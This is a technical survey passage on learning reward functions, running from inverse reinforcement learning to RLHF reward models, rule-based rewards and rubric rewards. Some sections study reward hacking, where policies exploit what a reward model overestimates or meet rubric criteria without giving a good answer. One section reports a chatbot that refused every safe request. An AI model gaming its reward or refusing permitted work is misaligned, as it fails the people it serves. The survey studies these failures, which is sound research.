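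GPIRL did about as well with demonstrations recorded from people driving as with simulated ones. The human driving result is useful evidence because the simulated demonstrations came from the same maximum-entropy model that GPIRL assumes, which favours GPIRL and linear maximum entropy over the margin-based methods.

Levine and colleagues also ran Abbeel and Ng's projection method, Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic algorithm, maximum-margin planning, MMPBoost and LEARCH. All five did consistently worse than GPIRL, FIRL and linear maximum entropy. Two of them learn nonlinear costs, so a linear reward with a good model of the expert's mistakes beat a nonlinear cost without one. On the highway task, Levine and colleagues list linear maximum entropy with the sparsity penalty among the three best methods.

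They concede that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards. They expect linear maximum entropy to do about as well as GPIRL when the designer already knows good features, but say it is often difficult to be sure of this in practice.

### Conjunctions with a prior

GPIRL's reward is hard to interpret because it consists of a list of reference points and a kernel. Choi and Kim (2013) returned to conjunctions, but put a probability distribution over them instead of growing a tree. Their component features are yes/no statements. Each composite feature is a conjunction that can include, negate, or omit each statement, so M statements give up to 3^M composite features.

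Choi and Kim use the *Indian buffet process* as a prior because the number of conjunctions the reward needs is unknown. The process is usually described as customers choosing from a buffet with endless dishes; here the customers are component features and the dishes are conjunctions. The first feature joins a random number of conjunctions, α on average. The m-th feature joins each existing conjunction with a probability equal to the number of features already in it divided by m, and then starts α/m new ones on average. With α = 1 and 128 features, the prior expects about 5.4 conjunctions, but the model can use more if the data support them. Another part of the prior switches most of the component features off entirely.

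The likelihood is the action formula from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm samples from the resulting distribution by proposing small changes, such as adding or negating a statement in a conjunction, or shifting a weight. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with a probability that depends on how well the changed reward fits the data. With 128 component features and four conjunctions, one sweep involves about 1,300 of these choices, and each change to the reward requires another run of the planner.

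On the field, "shade" and "shade and road" pick out the same cell, so trips on route B can't be used to distinguish them, and the sampler will visit both. On a new map with shaded grass, the averaged reward for that cell lies between the rewards the two features would give, whereas FIRL's tree uses only one of them.

Choi and Kim tested their method on their own version of objectworld, with ten training grids and ten new grids for each training grid. Their method found 4 features where FIRL produced 21, because in FIRL every state belongs to exactly one leaf. Two of the four matched the true regions exactly, with weights of 8.61 and −11.53. The other two included an irrelevant third colour, and one of them made the penalty 7.29 larger near that colour. The true penalty is twice the bonus, while the learned penalty is between 1.2 and 2.2 times the learned bonus.

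Choi and Kim's method performed as well as GPIRL and better than FIRL when the expert was optimal. When the expert picked a random action 20% of the time, the method beat both, so the ranking depends partly on how the simulated expert makes mistakes. Choi and Kim conjecture that their likelihood tolerates noise better. On a highway with 31 component features, their method beat FIRL but did slightly worse than GPIRL.

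*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) selects state features automatically for continuous control tasks and describes the resulting reward as easier to inspect and change than a neural-network reward.

### Taxis in San Francisco

Results on real drivers differed from those on objectworld. Choi and Kim used 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, on a map of 20,531 road segments, to predict each driver's turns and route. The linear methods received all the component features, which described the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Choi and Kim left out FIRL and GPIRL because neither was easy to adapt to trips with different destinations.

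| Method | Turns predicted | Route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights from counting how often drivers used each feature | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Linear reward, maximum entropy | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Linear reward, Bayesian | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Learning conjunctions improved route predictions by 1.8 percentage points over a linear reward with the same likelihood, which isn't much more than the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9. The two linear methods differed by 4.1 points, and their order was the reverse of that in Pittsburgh, where maximum entropy beat the action formula that the Bayesian methods use.

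The learned features help explain why the gain was small. Six of the nine were single statements, such as "hard left turn", which had the largest penalty, or "above 40 mph", which drivers avoided because their trips averaged only 2.27 miles. The most complex conjunction penalized turning on a highway, except for the soft right turn that leads to an exit ramp. A designer could have added that exception by hand, and a linear reward over the component features already captured most of the rest.

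## Are neural reward models still linear in their last layer?

Most neural reward models are still linear in their last layer, but their features come from training instead of a designer. A typical model turns its input into a list of numbers, the *embedding*. A final linear layer, the *reward head*, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The reward is still w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the embedding, but the designer no longer knows in advance what its entries mean.

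### Training a network on visitation frequencies

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum in the 2008 maximum-entropy method with a neural network, which required very few other changes. The slope of the objective with respect to one cell's reward is the expert's visitation frequency for that cell minus the learner's. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing slopes in a network, carries these differences from the network's output back to every weight. The 2008 method is the special case of a one-layer network.

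On objectworld, the coloured-object grid built for the Gaussian-process method GPIRL, a network with two hidden layers did about as well as GPIRL once it had enough demonstrations, but GPIRL needed fewer. The network also overfitted slightly more when the researchers added irrelevant colours. The network's advantage is speed, because its time to score a cell doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations or inducing points.

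The researchers then built a harder test, *binaryworld*, in which every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

GPIRL assumes that similar features mean similar rewards, but here changing one cell can turn the best block into the worst. Conjunctions don't suit the problem either. To single out one pattern, a conjunction has to name all nine cells, and 252 of the 512 patterns have a non-zero reward. The network clearly beat both approaches, as well as the linear method. If n is the number of blue cells and the rewards are +1 and −1, four hidden units are enough:

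r = 1·max(0, n−3) − 3·max(0, n−4) + 3·max(0, n−5) − 1·max(0, n−6)

This is a linear reward with weights (1, −3, 3, −1) over four features that no designer would be likely to think of.

In a final experiment, the input recorded only what was in each cell, so the network had to work out distances and neighbourhoods itself. This network needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the network with ready-made features.

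### Costs for a robot arm

Wulfmeier and colleagues still needed a grid and a planner that knew the dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) dropped both requirements in *Guided Cost Learning* and learned costs from a robot's raw state, such as the position and velocity of its gripper.

Nobody can compute Z, the sum over all paths in the maximum-entropy formula, for an arm with unknown dynamics, so Finn and colleagues estimate it from sampled motions. They weight each sample by exp(−cost)/q, where q is the probability that the current policy produces that motion. The estimate is poor if the samples are all bad motions, so the algorithm records a few motions, updates the cost, improves the policy a little under the new cost, and repeats.

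Their cost isn't quite linear in the last layer. The network computes up to 100 features y, and the cost is ‖Ay + b‖², with A and b also learned, plus a penalty on motor torque. Expanding the square gives a weighted sum of the 100 features, their 5,050 squares and pairwise products, and a constant. So this part of the cost is linear in the longer list, just as the old quadratic control costs were linear in x₁² and x₁x₂.

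Guided Cost Learning tested its method on a PR2 robot that had to put a dish in a rack and pour almonds into a cup, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task. The earlier method in the table, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also samples motions but doesn't adapt its samples to the cost.

| Task and cost | Earlier method | Policy learned together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
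|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, same formula on the raw inputs | 0% | 0% | – |

The reward in the last row is linear in squares and products of the raw inputs, so the improvement in pouring came from the network. The inputs for that task included visual features that another network had extracted from camera images. When the researchers tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, the problem was too underdetermined.

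The 34% is disappointing for a method that infers goals. Finn and colleagues explain that their learned cost functions tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, so they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. Abbeel and Ng, by contrast, wanted a reward that would remain useful beyond any particular policy.

### Frozen and trained embeddings

If the learner freezes φ and fits only the last layer, the earlier methods work unchanged. The feature expectations μ(π) are now totals of learned features, and the maximum-entropy and maximum-margin fits of w are convex again. A Bayesian learner can test a new w without rerunning the network, because the features of the demonstrations stay the same.

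Training φ as well removes these conveniences. Each training step changes the features, so the learner has to recompute the expert's totals, and the problem is no longer convex. Distances between feature totals also become hard to interpret. Dividing every feature by 10 and multiplying every weight by 10 leaves the reward unchanged, but the distance between the totals for routes A and B on the field falls from 3.6 to 0.36. Abbeel and Ng's bound therefore holds only if the length of w is limited, and a freely trained network has no such limit.

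Neural reward models keep one property of the linear case. If maximum-entropy training reaches a point where the gradient for the last layer's weights is zero, the expert's and the learner's feature totals match, whatever features φ the network has learned. But the match can be uninformative, because if every hidden unit outputs zero for every state, every policy has totals of zero and matches the expert.

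### A hundred thousand rewards in five minutes

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, make the most of a frozen embedding. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from ranked demonstrations of Atari games, without seeing the score:

1. Rank 12 demonstrations, which gives 66 pairs. (The researchers took the rankings from the true game scores.)
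2. Train a network that turns each short stack of screen images into 64 numbers, then freeze it.
3. Add up the 64 numbers along each demonstration, and store the 12 totals.
4. Start with a random w of length 1. Change it slightly at random, compute how probable the 66 rankings are under the new w, and keep or reject the change accordingly.
5. Repeat step 4 many times and collect the weights.

Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for comparisons:

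P(j preferred to i) = exp(w·μ_j) / (exp(w·μ_i) + exp(w·μ_j))

This is the maximum-entropy path formula with only two paths, so it needs no planner. Scoring the 12 demonstrations under a new w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning must solve the game for each candidate reward, so one sample would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

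They then trained game-playing agents on the average of the sampled rewards. The table compares these agents with the best demonstration and with agents trained by two other methods. T-REX, an earlier method, fits a single reward to the same rankings, and GAIL trains an agent to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
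| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

The agents beat the best demonstration in every game, which a method that matches the expert's totals isn't designed to do. However, the embedding may explain most of this result. The researchers trained it on the rankings and on four tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next state or the action between two screens. When they used the label-free tasks alone, the agents scored 0 on Enduro and under 200 on Beam Rider. The rankings therefore influence both φ and then w, and this double use could make the posterior too narrow.

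### Testing the posterior on an agent that does nothing

Having many plausible rewards allows a cautious estimate of how good a policy is. Brown and colleagues played each policy 100 times, averaged its feature totals, and multiplied the averages by each sampled set of weights. They took the 5th percentile of the results as a lower bound on the policy's return. They also included a deliberately misleading test case, an agent that never acts, which in some games survives for almost 100,000 steps without scoring.

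| Game and agent | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |
| Seaquest, does nothing, after one more ranking | −322 | −578 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the average was misleading but the lower bound was not. In Seaquest, nearly all the sampled weights led to the same wrong answer. The method's prior may have contributed, because it requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative total reward, which favours weights that give a small reward for every step survived.

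Adding one ranked segment of the idle agent's play fixed the Seaquest estimate without changing the embedding φ. So the features in φ were already enough to distinguish idling from playing, but the original rankings hadn't covered idling. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are only as good as the features, the sampling and the rankings, and they list detecting a missing feature as future work.

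### Reward models for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a single linear output. Given a prompt x and a response y, it computes an embedding φ(x, y) and the reward w·φ(x, y). It gives one reward to the whole response instead of summing rewards along a path.

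Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one comparison is

−ln σ( w·[φ(x, y₊) − φ(x, y₋)] )

where y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If φ is frozen, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between embeddings, and it is convex. Each step moves w towards the features of the preferred response minus the features the model expected, which is the maximum-entropy update again.

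On the field, suppose a person with weights (−1, −2) compares routes and prefers A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. The differences in feature totals are (3, −2) and (6, −4), so the comparisons reveal only 3w₁ − 2w₂, as the demonstrations did.

### How far the theory applies

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear in a known and fixed φ. They then bound the error of the fitted weights. The typical error in a predicted reward difference, over the pairs that people compared, is at most about

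C · (2 + e^R + e^(−R)) · √( (k + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons, R bounds the size of the rewards, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and C is an unspecified constant. For R = 1, k = 4,096 (the embedding size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model) and 80,000 comparisons, this is about 1.2·C. Reward differences can't exceed 2, so the bound promises almost nothing. With an embedding of 512 numbers, it is about 0.4·C.

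A small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data the reward is fitted to. This could happen if people compare routes A and C thousands of times but compare a new route D only once, and D happens to win. If D has its own feature, the fit gives that feature the largest weight allowed, and the robot takes D every day.

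Their remedy is to score each policy by the lowest reward, relative to a reference feature vector, that it could have under any plausible weights. With this pessimism, the loss shrinks like √(k/n) if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy well. Like the zero point in inverse reward design, the choice of reference can matter when the data don't determine which policy is better. On the second field, using either the road route or the grass route as the reference favours that route. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

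Real reward models break the assumption of a fixed φ. Zhu and colleagues note in a footnote that they fix φ for simplicity, although InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, can train it further while learning the reward. Their pessimistic algorithm also can't be applied directly when the whole network is trainable, but they see a rough substitute in the penalty that InstructGPT's training uses to keep the policy close to the original model.

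It is harder to check whether a person's true preferences are linear in some network's embedding. A good fit on held-out comparisons supports the assumption only for responses similar to the ones people have already compared.

### Uncertainty in the last layer

Several recent reward models estimate uncertainty for w alone, because doing so for a whole language model takes too much computation. A common method is the *Laplace approximation*, which finds the best-fitting weights and then treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on them, narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

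Suppose the person on the field has compared A with B 100 times, and the learner starts with a standard normal prior on each weight. The approximation gives the reward difference between A and B a standard deviation of about 0.23. The standard deviation is about 2.3 for the two routes on the second field, because their comparison depends partly on the direction (2, 3), about which the data provide no information. A learner that can ask questions should therefore ask the person to compare those two routes.

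*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses this idea for language models. After ordinary training, it applies the Laplace approximation to a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen model and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request.

Other designs place the uncertainty elsewhere. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses two heads to output the mean and variance of the reward. The variance tends to fall for comparisons that the model predicts correctly and rise for the others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final weights as random to represent uncertainty about what they should be, and the embedding as random to represent ambiguity in people's preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026)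 infers a distribution over the reward from a few examples supplied when the model is used.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the most common ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including Bayesian inference and groups of small networks on top of one embedding. It counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and gives higher scores to methods that are confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Model size and initialization mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that they would have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling. The quality of φ therefore seems to matter more than the method for estimating uncertainty on top of it.

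Uncertainty about w also doesn't account for features missing from φ. The pond on the second field has neither feature, so the Laplace approximation gives its reward a standard deviation of exactly 0, even though it is the one terrain the robot has never seen. A neural embedding can cause the same failure if it places an unfamiliar input close to familiar ones.

### Giving the learned features names

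A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a single recognizable topic. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model whose linear head takes such features as input instead of the usual embedding.

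They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3 models, using about a billion tokens of text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. They discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder, and trained a linear head and the layers below the autoencoder on about 80,000 comparisons. The reward is the weighted sum of the active features.

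GPT-4o, another language model, described each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature, with a weight of +0.0008, responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations. A designer can change a feature's weight by hand without changing the reward for responses in which that feature is inactive. When the researchers did this for a group of safety features, rewards changed substantially on the target data and barely elsewhere. They also report that their model outperforms conventional reward models.

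This is close to the designer's old position, with named features and adjustable weights, except that the features are named after training. The names may be less reliable than they look, because the researchers fitted the dictionary to the original model's activations and then trained the layers that produce those activations. GPT-4o described the features after that training, so the descriptions are up to date, but nothing in the training keeps each feature tied to a single topic. The head also has nearly as many weights as there were comparisons to learn them from.

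*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for safety-related features in a reward model, without changing the model. It then tests the features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data.

### Inputs that training never reached

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features. A person can check a designer's list of features for omissions, which is harder to do with a learned embedding. The condition may hold for an embedding on every training input and still fail on a new map.

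Suppose that no cell on the binaryworld training maps has more than four blue cells in its block. A network can then fit the reward perfectly with one hidden unit, max(0, n−3), and a weight of 1, where n is the number of blue cells in the block. On a new map where some blocks have five blue cells, an expert spends two steps on cells with n = 4, for a feature total of 2 and a true reward of 2. A robot that spends one step on a cell with n = 5 and one on a cell with n = 3 has the same feature total, but its true reward is −1.

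A robot that maximizes the learned reward heads for cells with n = 9, where the network predicts 6 and the true reward is 0. Policies trained against a reward model tend to move towards inputs like these, where the model most overestimates the reward. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study of language models by Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward first rose and then fell as the policy kept optimizing the learned one.

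New comparisons on the inputs the policy reaches can help, as the extra ranking did in Seaquest, but only if some weighting of φ's features can produce the correction. In this example none can, since no weight on max(0, n−3) gives +1 at n = 4 and −1 at n = 5. The learner has to retrain φ, then recompute the stored feature totals and the posterior over w.

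## Where are linear rewards over named features still used?

Engineers still use named features to plan routes, teach robots what individual people prefer, and train language models. Few of these systems use only the plain weighted sum from 2004. Most add something to make up for what the features leave out.

### A weight for every road

Google Maps is the largest published example. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, a Google team trained on 110 million recorded trips over a network of 200 million states. A state is a road segment, and an action is a turn onto the next one. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The team split the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each.

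The learning method combines three of the earlier ones. The simulated driver follows a maximum-entropy policy for the first H steps, then takes the highest-reward path to the destination. Setting H to 0 gives maximum-margin planning, H = 1 gives the action formula, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy. H = 10 worked best and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

The table shows how often each reward predicted a trip exactly in nine test cities. All the learned rewards started from the hand-tuned costs.

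| Reward | Parameters | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear in the features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One weight per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus one weight per segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network gained less than one percentage point, while giving every road segment its own weight gained about four. These weights form a table of rewards like the one Ng and Russell started with, and the reward is still linear, with one feature per segment. A few demonstrations are too little data to fit so many weights, but 110 million trips of about 100 segments each cover each segment roughly 30 times on average. An L1 penalty keeps most of the weights near zero.

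The large weights often point to errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers used the road anyway, so the learner gave that segment a large positive reward. Fixing this with a weight on road type or surface would also have changed the rewards of other roads.

However, the weights for individual segments don't transfer to roads outside the training data. The model that used only these weights was also badly overconfident. Its average negative log-probability for the routes drivers took was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear reward.

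The final model combined the network with the segment weights and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. Worldwide, it predicted 49.6% of driving trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned costs. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, describes this as a 16% relative improvement and gives a global figure of 24% for two-wheelers. The team had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so the 24% figure must come from the test cities. Barnes also mentions improvements in live experiments with users but gives no numbers.

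Google learned a reward instead of a policy because one reward per segment works for all destinations, whereas a policy needs an action in every state for every destination. Google computes the rewards once, stores them, and runs a fast graph search for each request.

The linear form also made training faster. Where a segment has only one exit, the team merged it with the next segment and added up their features, which more than doubled the training speed. Merging leaves a linear reward unchanged but is only an approximation for a neural network, although it had almost no effect on accuracy in their tests.

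### A few features and a few dozen questions

Robotics researchers often have only one person to learn from and little of that person's time. Demonstrations are also hard to give for an arm with many joints. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues instead show people two trajectories and ask which they prefer. The reward is linear in features of the trajectory, and the algorithm chooses each question to rule out as many weights as possible, whichever answer the person gives.

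Suppose the robot on the field knows that both terrains are costly, but not by how much. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can write w = −(cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0° and 90°. If the person compares routes A and C, the answer shows whether θ is above or below 56°, which rules out at least 34°. Comparing 5 road cells with 5 grass cells is better because it splits the range at 45°. If the person prefers the road, comparing 12 road cells with 5 grass cells then splits the remaining range at about 67°. With accurate answers, ten questions chosen this way narrow θ to a range of about 0.09°.

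The person has to wait while the algorithm works out each question, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, ask ten at a time. The ten individually best questions may be nearly identical (all of them would split the range close to 45°), so their algorithms also make the questions in a batch differ from one another. Ten evenly spread questions leave a range of about 8°, and three such batches leave 0.07°. This takes 30 questions in three rounds, whereas asking one at a time reaches a similar range with ten questions in ten rounds. With batches of ten, their guarantee allows for ten times as many questions.

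This line of work continues with equally short feature lists. *CRED* (2026) uses four features for a tabletop task and five for navigation: path length and the distances covered on paving, grass, asphalt and concrete. In its user study, the inferred weights controlled real robots. However, the study measured success against a reward that was linear in the same features, so it couldn't show whether a feature was missing.

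Merker and colleagues, who ask about neglected features, tested their method on a robot with ten questions. In their user study, they showed people simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would make the real arm safe to use, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward learned from such data overvalues behaviour they would reject.

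### When four features weren't enough

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tested how much a short list of features misses. Their driving simulator had four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen by the algorithm and 75 test questions that were the same for everyone.

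The researchers then added a fifth feature, computed by a small neural network trained on each person's answers. This feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the four features already predicted best. Adding a second learned feature did not improve predictions significantly.

The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its speed and heading, and its distance from the other car. The designers had built the four original features from nearly the same quantities, so the gain probably came from combining them in ways the designers had not thought of. The reward is still a weighted sum and the four original weights are readable, but the fifth feature has no name. Katz and colleagues could interpret it only by plotting it while varying one input at a time.

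*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. It calls linear rewards over hand-coded features "very limiting" but notes that active learning commonly needs the linear assumption to scale. Katz and colleagues point out that the Gaussian process approach still uses hand-designed features as its inputs.

*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) still uses named features but lets each feature's importance depend on the situation. For example, grass might matter more after rain. The robot learns this by showing a person two states and asking which one better respects a particular feature. People can also tell the robot which features don't depend on context, so it doesn't have to ask about those.

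### Features computed by a language model

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied how a chatbot should respond to requests that may be unsafe. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, they used a language model to compute the features, because a sensor can tell road from grass but not whether a chatbot's reply is judgmental.

The designers wrote short yes/no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model reads the request and the reply, and the probability it gives to "yes" for each statement is a feature. Five more features are the probabilities of classes such as "ideal" and "disallowed content". Each is a product of statement probabilities, so these features are conjunctions, like "wet and grass" in the earlier field example. The designers used 20 features for requests the chatbot should refuse outright, 23 for those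 it should decline with care, and 18 for those it should answer.

The total reward is the score of an ordinary reward model, trained on helpfulness, plus w·φ. Mu and colleagues fitted w to pairs of replies whose correct order followed from the rules, by minimizing

average over pairs of max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the total reward. This is a hinge loss, as in maximum-margin planning, with a fixed margin of 1, and it is convex in w.

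For example, suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 0, a judgmental refusal 0, and a reply with the dangerous content 2. The polite refusal must score at least 1 higher than the judgmental one, so the weight on "judgmental" must be −1 or lower. The judgmental refusal must also score at least 1 higher than the dangerous reply, so the weight on "disallowed content" must be −4 or lower. The weights depend on the helpfulness model's mistakes, so they must be refitted for a different helpfulness model.

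The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. A language model wrote the replies used for fitting, and about 300 requests per category were enough. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

They compared the result with a chatbot trained on helpfulness data alone and with one that also learned from human safety ratings. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

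| Training | Replies that were safe | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward clearly beat the human ratings on F1, but it led the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Its lead over that model was larger on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Automated checks found 69% of the helpfulness-only model's replies safe, compared with 96% for the model trained with the rule-based reward and 99.8% for the one trained on human ratings.

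The human ratings had also caused a failure that was hard to diagnose. The first chatbot trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Too few of the rated examples marked such refusals as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers discovered this only after training the chatbot and had to change the data and retrain. With rules, a designer can correct a faulty grader instruction, and the change applies to all the data at once.

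The fitted weights mattered less than the features. Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, equally spaced from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for disallowed content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. On a smaller chatbot, their F1 scores were 93.1 and 92.9, against 94.1 for the fitted weights. Refusal style suffered more, as only 3% of refusals had the ideal style with the smaller hand-set weights, against 77% with the fitted weights.

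The grader's quality mattered a great deal. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues also warn that the method, which suits behaviour that designers can split into explicit rules, would be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay.

### A new checklist for every question

Later researchers applied the approach to open-ended questions, where the important features differ from one question to the next. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own *rubric*, a list of weighted yes/no criteria. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, normalized so that rewards are comparable across prompts.

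A rubric for crossing the field might have two criteria, "at most two grass cells" and "at most five cells in total". Route A meets the first, C meets the second, and B meets both. B is therefore strictly best under any positive weights on the criteria, although no weighted sum of the cell counts could make it strictly best.

Rubric weights don't have to be learned from behaviour, as they are in classic inverse reinforcement learning. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), they may come from the rubric's designer, preference data, correlations among the criteria, or adjustments during training. The default is still to sum or average the criteria.

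That paper also shows that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose that, instead of yes/no verdicts, the judge gives good responses 0.9 and bad ones 0.1 on one criterion, and 0.6 and 0.4 on another. It ranks the responses correctly on both, but the policy gains four times as much reward from satisfying the first. In maximum-margin planning, the designer's choice of units caused the same problem.

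Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the assigned points with a model from educational testing. In its usual form, a response of quality q meets criterion j with probability σ(a_j(q − b_j)), where b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The verdicts x_j (1 if met, 0 if not) enter the log-likelihood together with q only through

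q · (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

so, for a fixed set of criteria, the estimated quality depends on the verdicts only through a weighted sum. The method replaces the designer's weights with estimated ones. It scored 1.7 points higher than standard training averaged over four benchmarks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest criteria in medicine and science. It can also skip some criteria, which saves requests to the judge.

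### Full marks for a bad answer

A policy trained on a rubric can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a good response. For example, a robot on the field that wades through four cells of pond crosses no grass and uses fewer than five cells, so it gets full marks, like route B.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this to the weighted sum. It keeps the criteria fixed and changes only how the judge combines them. Grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a response meets the whole group recovered a third of the loss in how appropriate the answers were. Asking the judge for one overall score based on the full list recovered nearly 40%. In science, the content of the criteria also mattered.

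Grouping criteria creates conjunctions, which Levine's regression trees also had to build. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) deal with a related error, in which a response gets credit for one criterion despite failing another that it depends on. Suppose a medical rubric gives one point for the right drug and one for the right dose. An answer with the wrong drug and a dose that happens to match gets half the marks, though it may be dangerous. They arrange the criteria in a graph, so that doubt about whether the drug is right also reduces the credit for the dose. This scored up to 15.5% higher than the plain sum on benchmarks that include health and writing, but someone has to specify the dependencies.

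*Rubrics as Rewards* also tests a single overall score, which removes the need to tune weights. But the designer can then no longer see how much each criterion contributed or correct one weight by hand, and these abilities were the main reasons for using named features.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) questions fixed weights more generally. It models a person's judgment as a weighted sum of readable qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, but argues that both the qualities and their weights can be inferred only once the prompt and the two responses are known. If so, weights learned on one question would be of little use for the next.

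### Features proposed by a language model

Writing a rubric for every prompt is too much work for people, so language models often write them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes systems in which a generator model proposes the criteria. It treats reward hacking as overfitting to a single brittle rubric. Generating several rubrics per prompt might help, because a response would have to satisfy all of them, but they could all omit the same criterion.

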